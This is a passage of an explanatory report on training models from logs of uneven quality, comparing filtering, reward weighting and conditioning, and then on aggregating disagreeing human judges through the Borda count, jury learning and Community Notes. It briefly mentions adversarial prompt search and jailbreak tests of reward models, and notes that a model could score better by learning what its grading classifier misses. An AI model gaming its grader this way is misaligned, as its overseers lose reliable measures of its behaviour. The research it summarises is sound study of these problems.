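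The settings explain some of the poor results for weighting. Toxicity scores run from −1 to 0, and the chosen temperature was 1, so under reward weighting the most toxic sentence possible still counted $e^{-1}=37\%$ as much as a harmless one, whereas tags separate the two completely. For toxicity, tuning also led to batches 16 times as large for the weighting methods as for the others, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. This may account for much of their lost ability. On personal data, where all the methods used the same batch size, advantage weighting did as well as plain pretraining.

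The comparison between tags and filtering is also slightly uneven, because the tags marked single sentences while the filter discarded whole documents. In January 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reported that filtering single tokens removed medical knowledge as effectively as filtering documents, with less harm to other abilities. A finer filter might therefore have narrowed the gap.

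Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out bad text. The worst prompt found for each model produced an average toxicity of 0.96 for the plain model, 0.16 for the tagged model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. For personal data, the tagged model did much better than the plain one on average over the prompts, but its worst prompt drew out more (a score of 0.058 against 0.036). In all these tests, the same tool labeled the training text and graded the output, so a model could score better by learning what kinds of bad text the tool misses.

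### What later language-model tests found

Later studies support the use of tags, though they rarely test tags alone. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses web addresses as tags, so it needs no quality scores. Asking for text from Wikipedia lowered toxicity on Korbak and colleagues' test, and did so more for a model trained with addresses than for an ordinary one. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rewritten pages and examples of refusals in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Harmful requests succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, but the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the tags.

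Discarding text also put a larger model at a disadvantage. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model given rewritten harmful pages and refusals from the start. Its average over seven ability tests was only slightly lower, at 36.1% against 37.2%. Tice and colleagues found that removing documents about AI gave a small benefit on top of adding examples of well-behaved AIs, but most of that benefit disappeared after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

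The timing of tags in training may matter less than Korbak and colleagues concluded in 2023. In their test, the personal-data score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the last half, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. In 2026, Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked nearly as well when they appeared only at the end. The two studies used different kinds of signal, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

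Filtering combined with a relative of unlikelihood training has kept knowledge of a subject out of a model better than filtering alone. *DETER* (November 2026) filters medical text out of pretraining and then trains the model against part of the removed text. At the largest scale tested, a model that had only been filtered needed further training on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to bring its loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. With the added training against removed text, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, though both amounts are small.

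### Simulated robots and excessive requests

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used D4RL, a benchmark of logs recorded by computer programs, to compare filtering with conditioning. They tested three simulated robots with three logs each. The medium log comes from a program that scores about a third as high as an expert, which scores 100. The replay log holds what a program recorded while learning to reach the medium level, and the mixed log is half medium data and half expert data.

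The filtered clone trained on the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns. The conditioned model was asked for the expert's return. A third model was also conditioned on return, but its training sampled high-return trajectories more often and included the conservative training that prepares a network for requested returns higher than any in the log.

| Log | Filtering | Conditioning | Conditioning with weighting and conservatism |
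|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.1 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Replay | 59.7 | 47.1 | 67.0 |
| Mixed | 104.3 | 98.1 | 102.9 |
| Average | 74.0 | 64.6 | 76.5 |

Most of the gap between filtering and plain conditioning comes from one robot, HalfCheetah. When conditioned on an expert's return, the model scored 16.2 on HalfCheetah's medium log and −0.4 on its replay log. On the other two robots, filtering averaged 81.7 and conditioning averaged 80.4. The filtering scores also come from an earlier paper, whose experimenters chose the requested return for each conditioned model by testing which worked best. Nguyen and colleagues considered this unrealistic for someone who has only a log.

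Conservatism alone raised the conditioned model's average from 64.6 to 73.1, while giving the best trajectories more weight, without conservatism, lowered it to 61.7. Combining the two gave the best result, 76.5. This was also better than training the conditioned model with conservatism on only the best trajectories, which averaged 71.8, probably because the weighted model still learned from the rest of the log.

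The ranking of the methods changed on a set of mazes where an episode either succeeds or fails. Conservatism left the conditioned model's success rate at 18%, and weighting raised it to 29%. Conservatism corrects for excessive requests, and asking for success is not excessive when the log contains successes. Successes were rare in the mazes, however, and weighting addresses that problem.

A network that can ignore its label has an advantage when the label requests an unreasonable return. Decision Transformer receives the requested return and the situation as separate inputs, and its performance held up when the request was too high. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the two inputs so that the network could not ignore the request, its performance fell sharply. But the tendency to ignore the label also makes conditioning useless when the label carries a weak but real signal, as in StarCraft.

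Methods that learn values did at least as well in the same comparison. IQL, which trains its policy with advantage weights, averaged 77.0, and CQL averaged 80.6. This ranking may not carry over to human logs, because Li, Misra and colleagues found in 2023 that even wrong rewards can work well on standard benchmarks of this kind.

### The same quality scores in three robot models

In October 2026, Yan, Gong and colleagues published the most direct recent comparison, *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. They used the same quality scores for filtering, weighting and conditioning. They trained three general-purpose robot models on 5,000 human demonstrations in a simulator, fine-tuned them on 354 demonstrations of 24 other tasks, and tested each version 1,200 times.

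An episode's score is the share of its steps after which the next ten frames show progress toward finishing the task. In the main version, moving toward an object counts as progress until the robot touches it. These scores correlated at 0.53 with human judgments of how much of each demonstration was productive.

No method was best for all three models. For π₀.₅, conditioning and weighting did about equally well, and both beat filtering. SmolVLA did best with conditioning. For X-VLA, filtering beat conditioning in all four versions of the test. Conditioning on the episode score beat plain cloning for every model, but repeating the training with different random seeds made that result much less certain.

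| Model | Plain clone | Conditioned | Relative gain in this run | Mean gain over three runs, ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 57.4% | 58.0% | 1% | 4% ± 6 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 74% | 23% ± 45 |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 8% | 6% ± 5 |

The differences between methods in a single run could easily be chance, and the three models also had different earlier training. But filtering by the main score beat a random half of the data by 1 to 6 percentage points in both models where Yan and colleagues tested this. With another definition of progress, filtering did 3 points worse than the random half in one of those models.

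Filtering and conditioning may also differ less than their descriptions suggest. Wang and colleagues point out in *ALIGN* that a filter can also keep useful recoveries if the classifier labels them good. The two methods then differ only in what they do with the examples labeled bad.

On a real robot, the amount of data mattered far more than the method. Pretraining on 19,250 simulated demonstrations raised the success rate from 9.6% to 31.7%. Adding quality tags raised it to 32.5%, or two more successes in 240 attempts.

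*AWLS* gives clearer evidence for weighting, from four simulated robot-hand tasks. The experimenters kept a clone fixed and trained a small network to steer it, changing only how much weight each demonstration got. With equal weights, the success rate stayed at about the clone's 55%. It also stayed there when the correct weights were shuffled among the wrong actions, which rules out uneven weighting alone as the cause of any gain. Training on only the better half of the demonstrations raised the success rate, and weighting all of them by advantage raised it most, to 62.2%.

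The quality of the data can also hide differences between methods. *χ₀* (2026) reports that data quality alone moved a robot's success rate between 20% and 60%, and that some changes in method helped a lot with poor demonstrations but not with good ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that scoring demonstrations for quality helped select data from mixed logs but could make policies worse in other settings.

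### Why the order changes

The label probably matters more than the method. In the invented log, replacing raw outcomes with accurate advantages raised filtering, conditioning and weighting each from 63.7% to about 80%. Korbak and colleagues had labels close to this ideal, because whether a sentence is toxic depends on the sentence and its context, not on luck or on what happens later, so a simple tag was enough. In StarCraft, one result labels more than a thousand actions and also depends on the opponent, so the successful methods used a value network to average over many games.

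The amount of data decides whether to discard the rest of the log. As a rough model, suppose that imitating everyone costs a fixed shortfall $b$, and that learning from $n$ records adds an error of $c/n$. A filter that keeps a share $k$ and removes all the bad play has no shortfall, but its error is $c/(kn)$. It beats the full log only if

$$n>\frac{c}{b}\left(\frac{1}{k}-1\right)$$

A filter that keeps half the records needs $n$ to exceed $c/b$, and one that keeps 2.3%, as the StarCraft filter did, needs an $n$ 42 times as large. StarCraft's many possible actions also make $c$ large, and the rating input makes $b$ small because the clone can already be set to play like a strong player. For robots trained on simulated demonstrations that don't transfer to the real world, $b$ is large, which is why TUCO could gain so much by discarding half of a much smaller dataset.

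## When people disagree about what good conduct is

So far, success in the invented log has had one meaning. Suppose a panel of judges now rates the two choices, and the judges want different things. One group cares about winning and gives steady 0.8 and gamble 0.4, the same as their success rates. The other group cares about whether both sides enjoy the game. These judges find steady play dull and give it 0.5, but they give gamble 0.9. If the second group makes up a share $q$ of the panel, the average ratings are

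$$\text{steady: }0.8-0.3q\qquad\qquad\text{gamble: }0.4+0.5q$$

Steady ranks higher than gamble when $q$ is below one half, and lower when it is above. If 51 of 100 judges care about winning, replacing two of them with judges who care about enjoyment reverses the ranking, even though the players and their choices stay the same. Quality is contested in cases like this, where informed judges disagree about which conduct is better and none of them has made an error.

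### Disagreement and noise

Asking more people is a good way to reduce noise. If all judges share one standard and each picks the better action 70% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. But if 60% of judges value winning and 40% value enjoyment, asking a thousand of them only gives a more precise estimate of that split, and the 40% will still object to the result.

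If each judge answers only once, we can't tell whether a 60–40 split comes from two groups with different standards or from a single group whose members err 40% of the time. Asking the same judges the same question again would help, because judges with firm standards would repeat their answers, while judges who err at random would repeat them only 52% of the time. Separating skilled from unskilled players also required repeated records of the same people.

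Some real disagreement remains after this kind of check. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite research on toxic comments in which more than a third of annotators, on average, disagreed with a "toxic" label even after a correction for noise. Experts disagree too. For *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three game researchers sorted toxic messages from game streams into eight types, and their agreement averaged 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of their disagreement may come from overlapping categories, such as aggression and bullying, rather than different values.

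### What each method does with a dispute

Suppose 60% of the judges value winning and 40% value enjoyment. The average ratings are then 0.68 for steady and 0.60 for gamble. The table shows what models trained on the invented log would do and how each group of judges would rate the result.

| Method | Chooses steady | Rating from judges who value winning | Rating from judges who value enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
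| Filtering by average rating | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Weighting by average rating, temperature 0.1 | 62% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One preference model, $\beta=1$ | 52% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Conditioning, set to "winning" | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Conditioning, set to "enjoyment" | 0% | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Filtering deletes all 580 gambles, so the training data contains none of the play that 40% of the judges prefer. A developer who later wants that kind of play has to go back to the original log.

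Weighting averages the two standards. The ratings are equal, at 0.65, only because of the temperature and how often people in the log happened to gamble, so their equality doesn't make the compromise fair. At half the temperature, the model would choose steady 78% of the time.

A single preference model pools all the judges' comparisons. Steady wins 60% of them, which gives a score gap of $\ln 1.5=0.41$. The gap would be the same if every judge preferred steady but erred 40% of the time, so the trained model can't be used to tell disagreement from error.

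If the data records which group each judgment came from, a model conditioned on the group can learn each standard separately. It can then play by either standard, but someone still has to choose which one. If the player chooses, their opponent may want the other.

### Whose writing a text filter keeps

When people disagree about which text is good, a text filter favors text that resembles its reference set. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3, its language model from 2020. The filter compares web pages with Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and matched each school with public data about its area.

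Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher. In a regression that controlled for the other factors, newspapers in entirely rural counties scored about 7 percentage points lower than those in entirely urban ones. Most of the other effects were small. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of 1 point. Together, the school and area data explained only 14% of the variation in scores between newspapers.

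Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A student's first-person account of life in a small town is therefore at a disadvantage even if it is well written.

The scores also failed to match several other ideas of quality. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy received similar scores. The scores of English exam essays depended heavily on the question but little on the examiners' grades. Prize-winning plays and poems tended to score lower than fan fiction.

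Gururangan and colleagues did not train language models on the filtered text, so their study doesn't show how much the filter changed what GPT-3 learned. School newspapers are also an unusual kind of writing. But the results make it hard to treat the filter as a neutral measure with some errors. A developer can replace the reference set, but the new set will also favor some writers over others.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

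Preference models have a similar problem, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out exactly what they compute when people disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as who the judge was. If the data contains unlimited comparisons, with every pair of options equally common, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by

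$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\text{ beats }b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, and an option counts as beating itself half the time. This is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An option does well if it wins a large share of its comparisons with all the others.

The Borda count can rank an option first even though most people prefer another. Suppose players in the example can also make a silly move. Judges who value winning rank steady first, gamble second and the silly move last. Judges who value enjoyment put gamble first, the silly move second and steady last. With 60% in the first group, the counts are

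$$\text{steady}=\frac{0.5+0.6+0.6}{3}=0.57,\qquad \text{gamble}=\frac{0.4+0.5+1}{3}=0.63$$

The silly move gets 0.30. Gamble comes first, although 60% of the judges prefer steady to gamble and steady would win if the silly move were not an option.

The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the judges who value winning claim to prefer the silly move over gamble, gamble falls to 0.43 and steady comes first. People who know that a company trains on their feedback could do the same. In a real log, the result would also depend on which options people compared, since some pairs are much more common than others.

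Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users prefer an answer that omits the grants, the model learns to omit them, even though the information is only a slight nuisance to most students and could determine whether some of the others can afford college.

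The Borda count in effect converts each person's ratings into percentiles and then averages them, so a strong preference counts little more than a mild one. This hurts the low-income students, but it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from controlling the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average rating from comparisons alone. Random errors are less of a problem, because the ranking normally comes out right if they follow the same distribution for every option.

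Their remedy is to give each option a range of scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each option, and its loss when people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a warning that people may be judging the option by different standards. Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, so it can represent two separate groups.

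Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on raters' comparisons of chatbot replies. Some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, but the combined data did not record which instruction applied. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

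| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of predicted scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of predicted scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row judges a reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores. This roughly halved the failures of the ordinary model and lowered agreement about helpfulness by two points. The conflict can also be detected from the models themselves, because the share of variation they could explain from the replies fell from 63% on the helpfulness data and 53% on the harmlessness data to 41% on the combination.

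This was a favorable test because the experimenters had combined two clearly different sets of instructions. They also did not train a chatbot with the new scores. Using the low end of the range isn't neutral either, because it gives something close to a veto to whoever likes a reply least. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but for jokes or political opinions it would remove anything that a small group strongly dislikes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still lists uncertainty and the aggregation of preferences among the field's persistent challenges.

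### Reports and verdicts in online games

Online games have produced very large records of people judging one another's conduct. From 2011, Riot Games ran the Tribunal for *League of Legends*. Players could report others after a match, and a panel of experienced players judged those with hundreds of reports. The panel saw up to five matches, including the chat, and decided by majority vote. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, analyzed 10.9 million reports about 1.46 million players in North America, Western Europe and South Korea.

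The reports alone are a poor record of conduct. Teammates were more forgiving than opponents about offensive usernames, even though everyone in a match can see them. When a player deliberately helped the other side, the odds that an opponent reported it were 16 times as high if someone had asked for reports in the public chat.

Bad play can also lead to reports of bad conduct. Blackburn and Kwak (2014) point out in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* that players knew Riot did not punish anyone for being unskilled. An angry teammate might therefore report a weak player for dying on purpose. A model that learned to avoid reported conduct would partly learn to avoid playing badly.

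*I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (Yin, Shen and Xiao, 2026) surveyed 98 players of various games and interviewed 19. It found that they reported other players partly to improve the community and partly for revenge.

The Tribunal's verdicts removed some of these errors. Its panels pardoned 19% of the accused in North America, 15% in South Korea and 14% in Western Europe. The accused had hundreds of reports against them, so when the panels pardoned a player, they often overruled many people who had been in the matches.

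The panels may also have applied different standards in different regions. They pardoned 17.1% of reports for abusive language in South Korea and 9.7% in Western Europe. But when someone had deliberately helped the other team, 48% of South Korean cases ended in an overwhelming majority for punishment, compared with 24% in Western Europe. Kwak and colleagues think South Korean players put more weight on the success of the group. However, each region's panels judged only their own players, so the cases may also have differed, and the figures don't prove a difference in values.

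Blackburn and Kwak trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the chat, the reports and how well everyone had played. Given one punished and one pardoned player, about 80% of the time it ranked the punished one as more likely to be guilty. It learned best from cases with overwhelming majorities. Replacing the panels with such a model would save a publisher most of the work, but Blackburn and Kwak's model was least accurate on cases where the panel had split.

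### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of judges explicit. A model first learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new item. A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, or four seats reserved for members of the group that a comment is about. The software fills the seats at random with annotators who match, averages their predicted ratings, repeats this for 100 juries and reports the median of the 100 averages.

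A jury of seven judges who value winning and five who value enjoyment would rate "steady" at 0.68 and "gamble" at 0.61. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its decision, here two seats, so the developer can see how close the decision was.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators. An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 on average. Adding each annotator's gender, race, politics and other group memberships to the model's inputs reduced the error to 0.81, and adding an identifier for each annotator reduced it further to 0.61. Most of the gain therefore came from differences within groups, which a model that gave each group one opinion would miss.

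They also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries in the analysis changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the annotators more than usual. The experiment did not test the new model with a jury typical of the original annotators, so some of the changes may be due to the model and not to the juries. The experiment also did not show that the changed decisions were better.

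Gordon and colleagues raise several objections to their own method. A developer who chooses racist jurors will get a racist classifier. A company may blame the jury for decisions that are the company's responsibility, and a database that links people's ratings to traits such as sexual orientation could leak. The simulated jurors' votes also don't change through deliberation, as real jurors' votes might. A more basic problem with applying the method to behavior logs is that few logs record who judged each action, let alone the judges' backgrounds.

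Even with a suitable jury, someone has to decide how to combine its ratings. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules for ratings $j_1,\dots,j_n$:

$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac{j_1^{\,1-\alpha}+\dots+j_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose 60% of the jury values enjoyment. Gamble then has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.62, but steady has the higher lowest rating, 0.5 to 0.4, so the same opinions can produce opposite results depending on $\alpha$. All of these rules also assume that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's.

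### Keeping several standards in use

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for an AI system to reflect disagreement without settling it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A steerably pluralistic model adopts whichever perspective someone asks for. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would.

Presenting every reasonable answer suits a system that gives advice. It could explain that steady play wins more often and that gambling is more fun, and let the player decide, but a program that plays the game has to choose one move. A model that gives every question two sides can also create false balance by making a fringe view look respectable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting how much support each view has, though they note that models are bad at this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement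 Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views, whereas an earlier system combined separate models of different communities.

Plain behavior cloning comes close to the distributional kind, since a clone reproduces the frequencies in its log. Copying this mixture is a drawback when some people are unskilled, but it preserves minority opinions when competent people disagree. Later training to follow human preferences can undo this. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of people in the United States. The distance between them, where 0 means identical, rose after this training from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. However, a model that matches a population will express harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

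Steering conditions a model on a perspective instead of a rank or return. Recent work has found problems that a simple accuracy score can hide. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that conditioning a model to match the opinions of one of 13 groups also changed how sycophantic it was. The changes differed between groups, and some measures rose while others fell, so the changes canceled out in the average. The models also did not reflect disagreement within each group, and people who belonged to none of the 13 had no model. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models that apply different organizations' policies. In one field, the models differed widely in how closely they followed an organization's reasoning but made similarly accurate decisions, so checking only the decisions would not reveal whose values a model was using.

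Some researchers train a separate reward model for each group. Small groups provide little data, so *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses scores from a general reward model to help train models for particular countries. It treats very large disagreements with the general model as a possible sign that a country's model will become too biased. But those disagreements may also reflect the country's most distinctive views, and discounting them would bring back some of the averaging that separate models are supposed to avoid.

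Testing any of these systems requires knowing what a person with given values would want. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can adapt to a user's values, notes that real data often leaves this unclear. Behavior logs have the same problem because they show what people chose but seldom why.

### Agreement across opposed groups

Another approach is to look for conduct that people approve of despite their differences. The best-known example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

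*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the model's prediction of how user $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

The constant $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how much more or less readily this user does so. The model infers a scale of viewpoints from the ratings, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on it. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The last term, $i_n$, is the note's approval that shared viewpoint can't explain. A note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Otherwise it needs more ratings.

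Training minimizes the prediction errors plus penalties on large values. The penalty is 0.15 for $i_u$ and $i_n$ but only 0.03 for the viewpoints, so the model explains approval by shared viewpoint where possible, and a note needs support from both sides to get a high $i_n$.

To apply this to the invented game, suppose that judges who value winning have a viewpoint of $+1$ and those who value enjoyment $-1$. If we ignore the penalties and differences in generosity, the ratings split up exactly:

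$$\text{steady}=0.65+0.15f_u,\qquad \text{gamble}=0.65-0.25f_u$$

Steady and gamble tie at 0.65, so the method gives no reason to prefer either. If a third style of play, steady but friendly, got 0.7 from everyone, it would come first even though neither group likes it best. Looking for agreement works well when such an option exists, but otherwise it leaves the dispute open.

The ratings alone don't fully determine $i_n$. If we add the same number to every user's viewpoint, we can adjust each note's $i_n$ to keep all the predictions the same. The penalties determine which of these solutions is chosen, and since they are summed over users, the number of people on each side can still affect which notes count as helpful.

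The model also uses only one scale of viewpoints. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting and expects to add more dimensions as the data grows. Until then, a note could get a high score because people on both sides of the main divide like it, even if people on one side of another divide reject it. In a game, the main divide might be between competitive and casual players, and the other between veterans and newcomers.

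*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used 200 dimensions to analyze 34.6 million ratings by about 406,000 people. The distribution of similarity between pairs of raters had two peaks, so pairs tended to be either clearly alike or clearly different. This supports the idea of opposing camps, but it doesn't show that a single scale captures every important disagreement.

If the groups are already known, a simpler rule works without inferring people's viewpoints. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this rule max-min agreement. It ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Group size makes no difference, so whoever defines the groups has a lot of power. They could give a small faction a veto by making it a separate group.

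### When one standard should apply to everyone

When a question has a correct answer, disagreement about it is no reason to teach a model several answers. Sorensen and colleagues agree that pluralism is less necessary when there is a single correct objective, such as performance in a two-player game. If the invented game is a tournament and the players want to win, the judges who value enjoyment are answering a different question. Separate standards would also make a customer-service system less predictable, and its users need to know how it will behave.

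A common standard is also necessary when conduct affects people who didn't choose it. Players can reasonably differ about whether to gamble, but a player who thinks insults are acceptable and one who doesn't may end up in the same match. If each follows a personal standard, the second player is still exposed to the first player's insults.

The consent of some of the people involved may not be enough either. *Riot zbanował niemal 300 tysięcy kont. Smurfy i boosterzy na celowniku* (Petryszyn, 2026) reports that Riot recently penalized rank manipulation, including boosting and "hitchhiking", in which a player gains rank by teaming up with someone much better, often for money. Both parties agree to such a deal, but their opponents don't. Riot justifies the penalties by saying it doesn't want the time other players have invested to lose its value.

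Treating such limits as just another opinion to combine with the rest can fail badly. Suppose a player can abuse opponents until they resign, which wins 85% of games. Judges who value winning rate abuse 0.85, and those who value enjoyment rate it 0.1. Abuse then gets a higher average rating than steady play whenever fewer than one judge in nine values enjoyment. Using the lowest rating instead of the average would rule out abuse on this panel. But if the panel includes only people who enjoy abusing others, or who never have to face abuse, no method of combining their ratings will rule it out, including the search for agreement across groups.

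It is safer to remove prohibited conduct first and then combine opinions about what remains. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by restricting pluralism to reasonable answers and acceptable perspectives, and they give hate speech as an example of something a developer may want to exclude. A filter suits the first step because it deletes the rejected examples, although a model that has to recognize abuse may still need to see some examples of it labeled as bad.

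People will also disagree about what belongs on the list, as the split verdicts on abusive language suggest. The case for a fixed rule is strongest when the harm is clear and falls on people outside the agreement. It is much weaker for matters of style, where a developer's taste can easily be mistaken for a safety rule. For example, Riot can ban boosting in every region without deciding whether steady or adventurous play is better.
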